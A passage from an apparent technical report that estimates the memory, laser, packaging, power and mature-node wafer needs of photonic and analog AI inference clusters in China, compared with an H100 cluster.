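The cluster could also keep the weights in SRAM and avoid reading them from DRAM. At 500 MB per processor, 2,000 processors could hold a trillion 8-bit weights, and the whole cluster could hold 378 copies. This avoids the HBM shortage but requires more logic wafers, because the SRAM makes the control dies so large.

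### What analog cells save

Analog in-memory chips avoid most of this traffic. A language model reads both its weights and its KV cache on every pass (Dayo, Drewes and colleagues, 2026, *3D Long-Term Memories (LtRAMs) for Model-Resident Inference Architectures*). An analog chip never has to fetch the weights, so it only has to read the cache.

That can still be a lot of traffic. With a 128,000-token context, LLaMA-3 70B has to read its 42.9 GB cache 20 times a second to write 20 tokens a second for one user:

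42.9 GB × 20 ≈ 860 GB per second

That is about a quarter of an H100's bandwidth for a single conversation. An analog cluster could manage with a small amount of ordinary DRAM for short contexts, but for long ones it would need fast memory in quantities similar to a GPU cluster's. Photonic attention hardware has the same problem. Park and Park's *PRISM* observes that the hardware's memory traffic grows in proportion to context length, as it does on a GPU. The paper proposes using light only to choose which blocks of the cache to fetch, which would reduce the traffic.

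Some photonic designs also store weights in place. *SKYLIGHT* (2026) proposes phase-change cells that hold each weight in the optical circuit and need no power to keep it. For large models, however, only electronic cells are small enough. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* assumes 500 µm² for a compact phase-change cell. A trillion of them would cover 500 square metres, so one copy of the model would take more than 7,000 wafers of 300 mm, compared with 57 wafers of Mythic's flash chips.

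### Lasers and indium phosphide

Lightmatter's processor uses 1.6 watts of light, so the cluster needs about 1.2 megawatts of light. Silicon emits light very poorly, so the lasers for silicon photonics are usually separate chips made of indium phosphide, a compound semiconductor. A powerful laser of the type used in data-centre links emits a steady 100 milliwatts, so each processor needs 16 lasers and the cluster needs 12 million.

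The true number of lasers may be higher, because some light is lost between the fibre and the chip. Demirkiran and colleagues assume a loss of 2 decibels, or 37%, at this point. If the 1.6 watts is the light that enters the chip, each processor needs 26 lasers and the cluster needs about 20 million.

A laser chip of this power takes up roughly 0.5 mm². If half the chips work, a 3-inch indium phosphide wafer yields about 4,400 working lasers, and the cluster needs between 2,700 and 4,400 wafers, or 230 to 370 a month for a year. Bigger lasers or a lower yield would raise the number of wafers in proportion.

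China could probably supply the cluster's lasers. One laser maker in Shaanxi Province sold 17.7 million data-centre laser chips in 2025, up from 2.3 million in 2024, at an average price of about 22 yuan. The company makes 100-milliwatt lasers, though not all the chips it sold were that type. At the same price, the cluster's lasers would cost between 270 million and 440 million yuan, roughly $40 million to $60 million. China also refines about 70% of the world's indium, and since February 2025 it has required a licence to export indium phosphide.

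*How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026) reported warnings of a shortage of indium phosphide, the material used to make the lasers. It also reported that Nvidia had reportedly committed $4 billion to two American optics companies, Coherent and Lumentum. A photonic cluster would compete for lasers with the optical links that connect ordinary GPUs. The shortage looks like a bigger problem for American buyers than for Chinese ones. At the time, US regulators were drafting a ban on new Chinese optical transceivers, the modules that convert signals between electricity and light. If the ban cuts Chinese companies' exports, they may have more lasers to spare for customers at home.

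The number of lasers depends heavily on the optical design. Lightmatter applies the weights electrically, and designs that do more of the computation optically lose more light. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* finds that the total laser power of a passive crossbar grows with the size of the grid to the power of 2.5, so doubling the rows and columns gives four times as many multiplications but needs 5.7 times as much laser power. The study puts the practical limit at around 100 milliwatts of on-chip laser power per input, which keeps fast crossbars small.

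In ADEPT's mesh, light passes through 257 interferometers in a row. At the assumed loss of 0.04 decibels per interferometer, about 9% of the light gets through. At 0.23 decibels, the case study's figure for an ordinary heated interferometer, about a millionth would.

### Assembly and testing

*An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency*, the paper that describes PACE, attributes the slow progress of photonic computing partly to the scarcity of advanced packaging that can handle optics. Lightelligence mounted PACE's optical and electronic chips in a 2.5D package, in which a shared base connects the dies. Lightmatter stacks its optical and electronic chips, which shortens the connections but makes a bad die harder to replace. In an article with the same title as the paper, Lightelligence (2026) says its newer Tianshu card also stacks chips, connects them vertically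 through the silicon, and carries its own light source.

Lightmatter's six-chip package needs about six die attachments, two to join the control dies to the base and four to join the tensor cores to the control dies. The photonic cluster therefore needs 4.5 million attachments, of which 3 million are stacking steps. Each H100 has one processor and five working memory stacks side by side, so the GPU cluster needs about 300,000 attachments, not counting the layers inside the memory stacks.

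Each package also needs optical fibres, which must line up with the waveguides to within about a micrometre. With one fibre per laser, there are 16 per package and 12 million in the cluster. If a machine took one minute per fibre, about 25 machines could finish the work in a year. A more ambitious design could need many more fibres per package. Lightmatter (2025) lists 256 fibres and 34 chiplets for the Passage M1000, its package for connecting chips.

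A package works only if every step succeeds, so the yields multiply:

package yield = (yield per die attachment)⁶ × (yield per fibre)¹⁶

The table applies this to the estimates of 3,000 wafer starts a month for tensor cores and 2,800 for 12 nm control dies, assuming that 99.9% of fibre attachments succeed and that any failed step ruins the whole package.

| Yield per die attachment | Package yield | Tensor-core wafer starts per month | Control-die wafer starts per month |
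|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 3,100 | 2,900 |
| 99% | 93% | 3,200 | 3,000 |
| 95% | 72% | 4,100 | 3,900 |
| 90% | 52% | 5,700 | 5,400 |

An experienced packaging company might reach the second row, while a new line could easily start near the bottom. With 256 fibres instead of 16, even a 99.9% success rate per fibre would leave only 77% of packages with every fibre working. Manufacturers can attach fibres in groups and include spares, so the actual loss may be smaller.

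Testing dies before assembly matters even more, because only about 3% of packages built from untested dies would have six good dies, counting the control dies. Optical dies are harder to test than digital ones because the tester has to send light through them, but they can be tested on whole wafers. Demirkiran and colleagues measured the optical parts for their design this way.

The chips must also be calibrated. According to Liu and colleagues, PACE relies on lookup tables that translate each number into the right converter setting, and on a thermoelectric cooler that controls the chip's temperature. Measuring 256 levels for each of PACE's 4,096 weights would take about a million measurements per chip. If calibration took one hour per processor, the 755,000 Lightmatter processors would occupy about 94 test stations running 8,000 hours a year. At one day per processor, they would occupy about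 2,300. Microring designs would be harder to calibrate, since *SKYLIGHT* reports that a ring's wavelength shifts by 70 to 100 picometres for every degree.

None of these steps depends on a fine process node, and Chinese transceiver makers, including Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, already join lasers, fibres and silicon in large volumes. Their biggest customer is the United States, according to Tom's Hardware. But a transceiver is much simpler than a stack of six large dies, and no company has yet made photonic processors in the hundreds of thousands.

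An analog cluster would be easier to assemble than a photonic one. Mythic's M1076 needs no fibres or stacked optics, so 6 million of them could go into ordinary packages. The factory would still have to check that every one of the 80 million cells on each chip can hold a finely graded value, which is a more demanding test than reading ones and zeros from a normal flash chip.

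## Electricity and cooling for the whole cluster

The best photonic processor that has run standard neural networks would need more power than the GPUs it replaced, even though saving electricity is one of the main reasons people give for computing with light. Estimates for analog in-memory chips are better, but much of their advantage disappears when the estimates include the rest of the system.

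### The GPU cluster

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 50,000 of them draw up to 35 megawatts (MW). Nvidia rates its eight-GPU server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, of which the GPUs account for 5.6. The rest goes to the host CPUs, ordinary memory, network cards, fans and losses in the power supplies. The cluster's 6,250 servers need about 64 MW.

Switches and optical links outside the servers add perhaps 5%, bringing the total to 67 MW. The building also needs power for cooling and loses some in its electrical equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the power entering the site divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. At an assumed PUE of 1.3, the site needs about 87 MW. With very efficient cooling and a PUE of 1.1, it would need 74 MW.

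### The Lightmatter cluster

Lightmatter's processor draws 78 watts, so the 755,000 that match the benchmark at 16 bits would draw 59 MW. That is 1.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, compared with 0.71 for the H100. The comparison understates Lightmatter's relative energy use, because the H100's 700 watts include its high-bandwidth memory and the photonic package has no such memory. For the 8-bit target, the H100 needs 0.35 picojoules per operation, while the photonic cluster needs twice as many processors and 118 MW.

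The lasers may add to this power draw. Lightmatter lists 1.6 watts of optical power separately from the 78 watts of electrical power and doesn't say whether the 78 watts include the electricity that runs the lasers. Lasers of this kind typically turn about 10–20% of their electricity into light, so 1.6 watts of light takes 8 to 16 watts of electricity, or 6 to 12 MW across the cluster. If the 1.6 watts is the light that enters the chip, a loss of 2 decibels on the way in raises the range to 10–19 MW. The totals below add 8 MW for lasers, assuming 15% efficiency and no such loss.

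Memory adds about as much power. *SMART-AIMC* (Chen, Stouraiti and Verma, 2026), which models an analog accelerator, puts the energy of reading high-bandwidth memory at 3.97 picojoules per bit. At that rate, the benchmark's full memory bandwidth takes 5.3 MW, which is already included in the GPUs' 35 MW. The GDDR6 chips that a photonic cluster could use instead need roughly twice as much energy per bit, so they would add about 10 MW.

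The host CPUs are a bigger problem. If each of the two Xeons in a Lightmatter server draws 250 watts, the pair draws 500 watts, compared with 624 watts for the eight photonic processors it serves. The cluster's 189,000 Xeons would then draw 47 MW. A company building at this scale would probably connect more processors to each host, and sharing each pair of Xeons among 64 processors would cut their total draw to 6 MW.

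Fans and power supplies might add 15% to all of this. With the same allowances for the network and the building as in the GPU cluster, the photonic site needs about 195 MW with Lightmatter's current servers, or 130 MW with shared hosts. The 8-bit target would need between 245 and 375 MW.

A country that can't buy H100s could also use older digital chips. Matching the benchmark at 16 bits would take 396,000 V100 GPUs, which draw up to 300 watts each, or 119 MW in total, twice as much as Lightmatter's processors. At 8 bits, a cluster of Google's 28 nm TPUs, which have a maximum rating of 75 watts each, would draw about 81 MW, less than the 118 MW for Lightmatter's processors.

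### Where the energy goes

Light can cross a chip and add up products while losing little energy. The energy use comes from putting numbers into the light and reading them out again. In the model that Zhu and colleagues use, each extra bit of precision doubles a converter's power. For converters limited by random electrical noise, *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) reports that power roughly quadruples with each extra bit.

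A large grid spreads this cost over many operations. If *N* inputs enter an *N* × *N* grid that already holds its weights, the chip makes *N* conversions on the way in and *N* on the way out, and performs 2*N*² operations:

conversion energy per operation = (*E*ᵢₙ + *E*ₒᵤₜ) / 2*N*

*E*ᵢₙ and *E*ₒᵤₜ are the energies of one input conversion and one output conversion. *LightCode* (Tomich, Zhong and Englund, 2025) assumes 10 picojoules for *E*ᵢₙ and 3.17 for *E*ₒᵤₜ. With those values, an 8 × 8 grid uses 0.82 picojoules per operation on conversion alone, more than twice what an H100 uses for the whole 8-bit operation, while a 128 × 128 grid uses 0.05 picojoules.

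The chip must also convert the weights. At 10 picojoules per conversion, a weight used for one input adds 5 picojoules per operation, and a weight used for 100 inputs adds 0.05. This makes attention energy-intensive, because its matrices change with the text.

These converter energies are very uncertain. The introduction to *LightCode* quotes 25 to 80 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per sample for a pair of converters, over 150 times less than the value used in the paper's own model.

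The laser has its own formula in Zhu and colleagues' model:

laser power = 10^((*S* + *L*)/10) × 2^*b* / (*η* × (1 − 10^(−*R*/10)))

*S* is the signal strength the detector needs and *L* is the optical loss along the way, both in decibels. *b* is the number of output bits, *η* is the share of the laser's electricity that becomes light, and *R* measures how completely a modulator can dim the beam. Adding three decibels of loss or one output bit doubles the power the laser needs. An imperfect modulator has a smaller effect, since one whose dark state still lets through a tenth of the light raises the laser's power by 11%.

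Zhu and colleagues also varied the grid size, number of wavelengths, precision and speed of their three simulated designs. Encoding data onto the light, mainly through the input converters and modulators, used the most energy throughout, ahead of the lasers and data movement. Larger grids and more wavelengths improved efficiency because they spread fixed energy use over more operations. Raising the speed improved efficiency by smaller and smaller amounts, while raising the precision reduced it sharply.

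One design, the crossbar, nevertheless used less energy per operation than Nvidia's B200, a newer GPU than the H100. The B200 performs about 4.5 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, so crossbar processors that used less energy would need less than 22 MW to meet the benchmark's 8-bit target. This is the strongest evidence that photonics could save power, but it comes from a simulation of Lightening-Transformer, a crossbar design that Zhu had proposed earlier.

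At the other extreme, Gong and colleagues estimate that LightMat-HP, the simulated high-precision processor, draws 170 watts. At its best simulated throughput, it uses about 26 picojoules per operation. Matching the benchmark at 16 bits would take 1.27 gigawatts for the processors alone. Even if all the converters were always busy, the processors would need about 440 megawatts.

| Part of LightMat-HP | Power (watts) | Share |
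|---|---|---|
| Digital-to-analog converters | 52.9 | 31% |
| Digital logic | 36.8 | 22% |
| Analog-to-digital converters | 33.2 | 19% |
| Laser | 20.0 | 12% |
| Memory | 15.4 | 9% |
| Scheduler and controller | 10.6 | 6% |
| Detectors | 1.5 | 1% |

The converters use half the power and the laser uses an eighth. The modulators have no row because Gong and colleagues treat them as passive and count the power that drives them under the converters. The figures for the electronics assume a 7 nm process, so a version with electronics from a mature-node fab would draw considerably more power.

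Conversion probably accounts for less of Lightmatter's consumption, because its grids are large. At *LightCode*'s values, moving data in and out would account for about 4% of the 1.19 picojoules. The processor also has 50 billion transistors and must stabilise about a million optical elements. Even 20 microwatts per element would total 20 watts, a quarter of the processor's power. It draws this power whether or not it is computing, and its grids accept only about 500 million inputs a second, so the constant draw adds a lot of energy to each operation.

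Photonic chips waste energy when idle because, as Jahannia and colleagues point out, the laser stays on while the chip waits for data. A chip that is busy half the time draws nearly the same power for twice as long, so each answer takes about twice the energy. GPUs also waste power when idle, but digital circuits can switch off unused blocks more easily.

### Moving work from a GPU to a photonic unit

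A data centre could keep its GPUs and use photonic chips only for matrix multiplications. Tomich and colleagues' compiler, *LightCode*, decides where each step of a model should run. They tested it in simulation on the prompt-reading stage of GPT-2 and Llama-7B, with one user at a time. When the compiler minimised energy, it sent the matrix multiplications to the photonic unit and cut energy use by up to 50% on the longest prompts. When it minimised time, it often left them on the GPU, and photonic offloading brought no gain in speed.

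The second result follows largely from the hardware in the model. The simulated GPU has 144 cores and performs about 123 trillion operations a second. The photonic unit has one core, which handles 20 multiplications at a time at 9.7 GHz, so it is about 300 times slower. Tomich and colleagues found that the best choice stayed the same when they varied the hardware parameters, but no modest change would close a gap this wide.

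The energy saving also applies to only part of the machine. *LightCode* estimates that a 400-token prompt on Llama-7B takes 0.22 joules, counting only arithmetic and a few memory transfers. An H100 running at its peak 16-bit rate would use about 3.8 joules for the same multiplications, because its 700 watts also power much that the estimate leaves out. Halving the energy *LightCode* counts would barely change a data centre's electricity bill.

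The saving would shrink further when the model generates its answer. Patel and Singh conclude that moving data takes orders of magnitude more energy than computing on it, which is consistent with the figures above. Reading an 8-bit weight from high-bandwidth memory takes 32 picojoules, while *LightCode* assumes 0.04 picojoules for the optical multiplication that uses it. If each weight is used for only one user each time it is read, even multiplication that used no energy would save almost nothing.

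### The analog cluster

Analog in-memory chips avoid the energy of moving weights by keeping them in the array. Ambrogio and colleagues report up to 12.4 TOPS per watt for IBM's 14 nm speech chip, more than four times the H100's 2.8 at 8-bit precision. At that efficiency, the benchmark's 8-bit target of 99 million TOPS would take about 8 MW.

But this figure leaves out the digital cores needed for the steps between matrix multiplications and the memory those steps would use. The chip has neither, so the team did that work elsewhere. The omission was small for speech recognition, where the analog tiles handled about 99% of the operations. A language model leaves more work for digital circuits, especially in attention.

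HERMES, IBM's 64-core chip, includes digital circuits for the networks it runs. Le Gallo and colleagues report 9.76 TOPS per watt in its fast mode, which would put the cluster at about 10 MW, but all the accuracy results come from the slower, more accurate mode. The fast-mode figures imply that the chip draws about 6.5 watts. If it draws the same in the slower mode, its efficiency falls to 2.5 TOPS per watt and the cluster's 6.1 million chips need 40 MW, slightly more than the GPUs.

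Chips made on an older node can still be highly efficient. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) cites a 28 nm analog design that reaches 128 TOPS per watt, compared with 5 for a digital multiplier at the same node. Both figures cover only the multiplying circuits. Chen and colleagues modelled a 28 nm system that combines such circuits with digital units, on-chip memory and high-bandwidth memory, and simulated one block of Llama-2-7B processing a 2,048-token prompt.

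| Part of the work | Billion operations | TOPS per watt | Energy (millijoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog path | 829 | 15.7–25.1 | 33–53 |
| Everything else | 69 | 1.24 | 55 |
| Whole block | 898 | 8.3–10.2 | 88–108 |

Chen and colleagues report that analog computing makes the weight layers 7 to 10 times as efficient as a digital version, depending on the precision of the converters, which ranges from 9 to 12 bits. The whole block improves only about fourfold. Less than 8% of the operations, including attention, run outside the analog path, but they use more than half of the energy. The digital version is a controlled comparison, not an optimised commercial chip. Chen and Verma also work at EnCharge AI, which develops analog chips.

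Meeting the benchmark's 8-bit target would take 10 to 12 MW at 8.3 to 10.2 TOPS per watt. This estimate applies to processing prompts, when each weight is used for many tokens. Generating an answer for a single user would take far more energy per operation, because the design keeps its working weights in volatile memory and loads them from high-bandwidth memory.

Jahannia and colleagues reach a less favourable result for analog designs, giving them an effective 4.0 to 5.8 TOPS per watt, compared with 12.5 to 17.8 for digital designs and 12.7 to 18.5 for photonic ones. They attribute the analog result to the designs' converters. At that efficiency, the analog cluster would need 17 to 25 MW. However, they simulated the photonic design and took the energy per operation for the other two from earlier work. Their digital figure is also at least four times what a complete H100 achieves, which suggests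 that the comparison omits much of the power a real processor uses. It doesn't show that analog systems must be less efficient than digital ones, but Chen and colleagues also find that converters use most of the energy inside an analog array.

Mythic's commercial 40 nm chip, the M1076, typically draws 3 to 4 watts, so 6 million of them would need roughly 18 to 24 MW, which is similar to the previous estimate.

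### Power and cooling for the whole site

For the table, we assume that the analog clusters need as much power for hosts, memory, fans and power supplies as the GPU cluster does. That is 29 MW, or about 5 watts for each of 6 million chips. The table's figures are in megawatts.

| Cluster | Processors | Rest of the servers | Network | Building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 35 | 29 | 3 | 20 | 87 |
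| Lightmatter, shared hosts, 16-bit | 59 | 36 | 5 | 30 | 130 |
| Lightmatter, present servers, 16-bit | 59 | 84 | 7 | 45 | 195 |
| Analog, Chen and colleagues' model, 8-bit | 12 | 29 | 2 | 13 | 56 |
| Analog, HERMES in accurate mode, 8-bit | 40 | 29 | 3 | 22 | 94 |

The processors in the first analog row use a third as much power as those in the H100 cluster, but the whole site uses almost two-thirds as much as the H100 site. Even if analog multiplication took no energy, the analog site would still need about 40 MW.

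Removing heat from photonic chips is fairly easy, because each package spreads 78 watts over about 1,400 mm² of tensor cores. An H100 produces nine times as much heat in a smaller area. Keeping the temperature even is harder. Jahannia and colleagues warn that a 5°C difference across a package that uses many wavelengths can mix up the signals. Heaters or thermoelectric coolers can correct this, but they use additional electricity.

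The photonic cluster would also need a much larger building. Lightmatter shows a rack with eight servers, so 94,000 servers would fill about 11,800 racks drawing roughly 12 kilowatts each. The GPU cluster would fit in about 1,600 racks of four servers each. Ordinary air cooling can handle a 12-kilowatt rack, so an older data centre could house the photonic machines if it had enough floor space.

Making the chips takes little electricity compared with running them. A fab uses roughly 640 kilowatt-hours per 300 mm wafer at 28 nm, 850 at 14 nm and 1,900 at 5 nm. Lightmatter's 36,000 tensor-core wafers and 34,000 control-die wafers would take about 51 million kilowatt-hours, as much as the finished site would use in 11 to 16 days. The analog cluster's 27,000 wafers would take about 17 million, and the GPU cluster's 1,130 logic wafers about 2 million.

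### Can China supply the power?

China used more than 10 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of over 1,100 gigawatts. The most demanding cluster in the table would use 1.7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, less than 0.02% of that total. This is also only about 2% of the electricity used by Chinese data centres in 2024, which the International Energy Agency estimates at about 100 billion kilowatt-hours.

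China already builds sites of this size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. The site would need about 140 MW if its chips were as efficient as H100s, and it probably needs more. A photonic cluster would need a suitable grid connection, as would any other large data centre.

The extra electricity cost is manageable too. With Lightmatter's present servers, the photonic site would use about 950 million kilowatt-hours a year more than the GPU site. At 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, this would cost about 470 million yuan, or $65 million, a year. Fifty thousand H100s cost well over $1 billion, so a buyer who couldn't get them might accept the higher electricity bill.

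Power becomes a more serious constraint at the scale of the largest American sites. Matching Colossus 2 would take 2.9 to 4.3 gigawatts with Lightmatter's processors, compared with about 1.9 with H100s. The Lightmatter cluster would need the output of several large power stations, and few places could deliver that much to a single site quickly. But China added more than 350 gigawatts of solar and wind capacity in 2024. Even allowing for hours without sun or wind, those additions could supply more than ten such clusters on average. Electricity is therefore unlikely to stop China from building a photonic or analog cluster, and it gives China little reason to choose photonics over older digital chips.

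## General mature-node capacity in China and the world

China already makes far more mature-node wafers than either cluster would need. The photonic cluster's tensor cores would need 3,000 300 mm wafer starts a month for a year, or 1,500 if every die works, and the analog cluster would need 2,240. Chinese fabs that can make mature logic have capacity for the equivalent of about 1.9 million 300 mm wafers a month. But the big Chinese foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, were almost full by late 2026, so most of a cluster's wafers would have to displace production of other chips.

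### Wafers made each month

The most detailed public count is the OECD's *The chip landscape*, which sorts capacity by the kinds of chip each fab can make. The table gives the OECD's figures for September 2025 in millions of 8-inch equivalents a month. "Upcoming" covers fabs under construction and planned fabs.

| Chip type | China, in production | Other leading producers | China, upcoming |
|---|---|---|---|
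| Mature logic (20 nm and above) | 4.23 | Taiwan 2.48, Japan 1.24 | 0.81 |
| Advanced logic (below 20 nm) | 0.39 | Taiwan 1.55, US 0.84 | Not given |
| Power and discrete | 6.28 | Taiwan 2.42, Japan 1.60 | 0.48 |
| Analog | 3.64 | Taiwan 2.09, US 1.90 | 0.57 |
| DRAM and NAND memory | 2.37 | South Korea 4.58, Japan 2.21 | 0.38 |
| Specialty memory | 0.92 | Taiwan 1.18, US 0.67 | Not given |

"Analog" here means chips that handle signals such as sound and radio, not chips that compute with currents. Power chips switch or regulate electricity, and more than half of the fabs that produce them produce nothing else.

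Mature logic capacity is the fairest comparison for the clusters. China's capacity is 4.23 million 8-inch equivalents a month, or 1.88 million 300 mm wafers. The three leading producers together have 3.5 million 300 mm wafers a month, so the world total must be somewhat higher. China's upcoming fabs would add another 360,000 300 mm wafers a month, three times what Japan and Germany plan combined.

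The OECD's figures combine wafer sizes, while the industry association SEMI counts 300 mm fabs separately. SEMI (2025) expected their capacity to grow by 7% a year from the end of 2024, reaching 11.1 million wafers a month in 2028. That implies about 9.7 million at the end of 2026. SMM's *SEMI*, a summary of the same forecast, gives capacity at 7 nm and below as 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 and 1.4 million in 2028, so it should be about 1.1 million in 2026. Much of the remaining 8.6 million is memory, and memory fabs seldom make anything else. In 2023, SEMI expected China to have a quarter of the world's 300 mm capacity in 2026, or 2.4 million wafers a month.

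The world's 200 mm fabs can process very roughly another 7 million wafers a month, mainly for power chips, analog chips and older logic. Those wafers have the same total area as about 3 million 300 mm wafers.

### Why published totals differ

The OECD counts a fab's whole capacity under every type of chip it can make. If a fab processes 40,000 wafers a month and can make both analog chips and specialty memory, all 40,000 wafers count toward each total. Adding up China's six categories would give 17.8 million wafers a month, far more than its fabs can make.

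The 4.23 million is therefore a ceiling on China's mature logic. Worldwide, only about a quarter of the fabs that can make mature logic make nothing else. If the same share applied to Chinese capacity, fabs devoted to mature logic would account for about 470,000 300 mm wafers a month. The 4.23 million could also be too low, because the OECD left out 375 fabs that it could not assign to any type. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) covers over 1,600 facilities, but more than 145 of them are future fabs or lines.

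Foundries also report capacity in different units. Nexchip, a foundry in Hefei, reports 300 mm wafers, while the larger foundry SMIC reports 8-inch equivalents, so comparing their figures directly makes Nexchip look less than half its real size. The standard factor of 2.25 for converting 300 mm wafers to 8-inch equivalents accounts only for area, although a 28 nm wafer goes through many more steps and takes more machine time than a 180 nm wafer.

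A growing company's capacity figure also depends on the date. In its reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (May 2026), the Shanghai foundry Hua Hong gives its 2025 capacity as 2.34 million 300 mm-equivalent wafers, an average of 195,000 a month. By the end of the year, its monthly capacity had reached 216,000.

### SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip

Company accounts avoid the double counting, and they are more recent. The table converts each company's capacity into 300 mm wafers.

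| Company | Period | Reported capacity or output per month | 300 mm equivalent | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Third quarter of 2026 | 1,116,800 (8-inch equivalents) | 496,000 | 97.3% |
| Hua Hong | Third quarter of 2026 | 636,000 (8-inch equivalents) | 283,000 | 102.9% |
| Nexchip | Average for 2025 | 139,000 (300 mm) | 139,000 | "High" |

The SMIC figures come from 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a news report on the company's results. SMIC also makes FinFET chips and does not report them separately, so its mature capacity is probably somewhat smaller than its total capacity. SMIC earned 78.9% of its wafer revenue from 300 mm wafers.

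Hua Hong's results for the third quarter of 2026 include Huali, a 300 mm business it had just bought from its parent group. Hua Hong's utilisation can exceed 100% because rated capacity is an estimate that depends on the product mix and the time allowed for maintenance. Nexchip's figure is its average monthly production, as given in GMT8 Press' *Nexchip Semiconductor Corporation (688249.SH) has announced during the hearing*. Nexchip gave no percentage for utilisation in September 2026 but said it remained high and orders were plentiful, according to National Business Daily (2026).

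SMIC and Hua Hong are also growing quickly. AnySilicon reported that SMIC added about 9,000 wafers a month of 300 mm capacity in the third quarter, after about 8,000 in the second. Hua Hong added about 19,000 in the third quarter. Together, the capacity they added that quarter was nine times what the photonic cluster's tensor cores would need.

Nexchip's next fab, Phase IV, is designed for 55,000 wafers a month at 40 and 28 nm. The Next Web (2026) reports that it will cost 35.5 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) and is expected to reach full capacity by the second quarter of 2028, so a cluster that started production in 2027 could not rely on the whole fab. Equipment began arriving in the last quarter of 2026, according to 中财网's *晶合集成Q3营收新高 毛利率跃升+四期扩产落地* (2026), a summary of brokers' research. TrendForce's *NexChip, Silan and Hua Hong Step Up Efforts in Advancing Mature-Node Foundry* (2026) reported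 that Nexchip finished developing its 28 nm logic process only in March 2026.

### The clusters as a share of capacity

The table divides the wafer estimates by each measure of capacity.

| Capacity | 300 mm wafers per month | Photonic, 1,500 | Photonic, 3,000 | Analog, 2,240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, all 300 mm fabs, end of 2026 | 9.7 million | 0.015% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Mature logic in China, Taiwan and Japan | 3.5 million | 0.04% | 0.08% | 0.06% |
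| Mature logic in China | 1.88 million | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| SMIC | 496,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Hua Hong | 283,000 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Nexchip, 2025 | 139,000 | 1.1% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Nexchip's Phase IV, when complete | 55,000 | 2.7% | 5.5% | 4.1% |

These shares are small enough that the uncertainty in the OECD's data hardly matters. Even if China had only 470,000 wafers a month of dedicated mature-logic capacity, the photonic tensor cores would take 0.6% of it. The OECD puts the average mature-logic fab's capacity at 47,000 wafers a month in 8-inch equivalents, or about 21,000 wafers at 300 mm. The photonic cluster would need a seventh of one such fab's output for a year, and the analog cluster about a ninth.

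The less favourable estimates change this only slightly. The high photonic estimate of 12,000 wafers a month is 0.6% of China's mature logic capacity and 2.4% of SMIC's capacity. Moving Lightmatter's control dies from 12 nm to 28 nm would add about 5,500 wafers a month to the middle estimate, bringing it to 8,500, or 0.5% of China's mature logic capacity.

A cluster the size of Colossus 2 would take about 66,000 wafers a month for photonic tensor cores or 49,000 for analog chips. The photonic version would need 13% of SMIC's capacity, which is more than the whole of Phase IV.

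### Full fabs and rising prices

Hua Hong has no unused capacity. SMIC, at 97.3% utilisation, has about 13,000 wafers a month of unused capacity in 300 mm terms, more than four times what the photonic tensor cores need. But this unused time is spread across many machines and processes, and making a new chip requires free time on every machine in its sequence.

Demand from AI data centres is part of the reason. An AI server needs many power chips to lower the supply voltage for its processors, and foundries make these chips at mature nodes. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, found that the ten largest foundries were using nearly 90% of their 200 mm capacity in 2026, up from around 80% in 2025, as I-Connect007 reported. TSMC and Samsung have been cutting 200 mm capacity, and TSMC also plans to reduce its mature 300 mm capacity over one to three years. Chinese foundries account for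 nearly 70% of the growth in mature 300 mm capacity.

SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that demand for power chips, specialty memory and controllers for AI had grown faster than the company expected (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Hua Hong's chairman, Bai Peng, said supply was tightening in some of its markets even as the company added capacity.

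Foundries have raised their prices as a result. Nexchip raised its wafer prices by 10% from June 2026. SMIC's revenue per wafer rose by about 11% in a year, although 凤凰网 attributes some of the rise to a change in product mix. TrendForce's *Wafer Fabrication / Foundry* bulletins reported in October that SMIC, Nexchip and Hua Hong were raising prices and expanding, and in November that tight mature-node capacity was still supporting prices.

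### Which chips would lose their place

Phone chips and cheap consumer chips are the most likely to lose wafer capacity. SMIC is already moving capacity from them to specialty memory and power chips, according to *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026), a note from the broker Everbright Securities. SMIC's managers expect wafer supply to stay tight in 2027 but see no grounds for raising prices on phone chips, because demand for them is weak.

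This shift gives a rough idea of how much capacity a foundry can divert. SMIC's revenue from phone wafers fell by about 10% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If the price of those wafers stayed the same, SMIC freed 300 mm capacity for about 8,000 wafers a month. That would be enough for the photonic tensor cores and the analog cluster together, although SMIC has already given that capacity to other customers.

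Display drivers, the chips that control a screen's pixels, are another candidate. 晶合集成's *截至2026年9月30日止三个月未经审计业绩公布* (2026), Nexchip's results announcement, shows that display drivers brought in 56.6% of the company's revenue and image sensors another 26.8%. If each product's share of wafers roughly matches its share of revenue, Nexchip makes about 79,000 wafers of display drivers a month and SMIC about 71,000 wafers of phone chips. Diverting a tenth of both would free 15,000 wafers a month, enough for five sets of photonic tensor cores or almost seven analog clusters. Screen makers would have trouble replacing the lost drivers, because Taiwanese foundries are also moving capacity from display drivers to power chips.

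The 15,000 is an upper estimate for any one design, because a chip has to be designed for a particular process. Hua Hong explains that customers design a chip around one node's rules, and that a chip designed for 90 nm cannot be made on a line for another node. Only two of its fabs can make its 65/55 nm chips. Even at the same node, a line may lack the steps for a different kind of chip. Before the merger, for example, Huali could not make Hua Hong's power-management chips.

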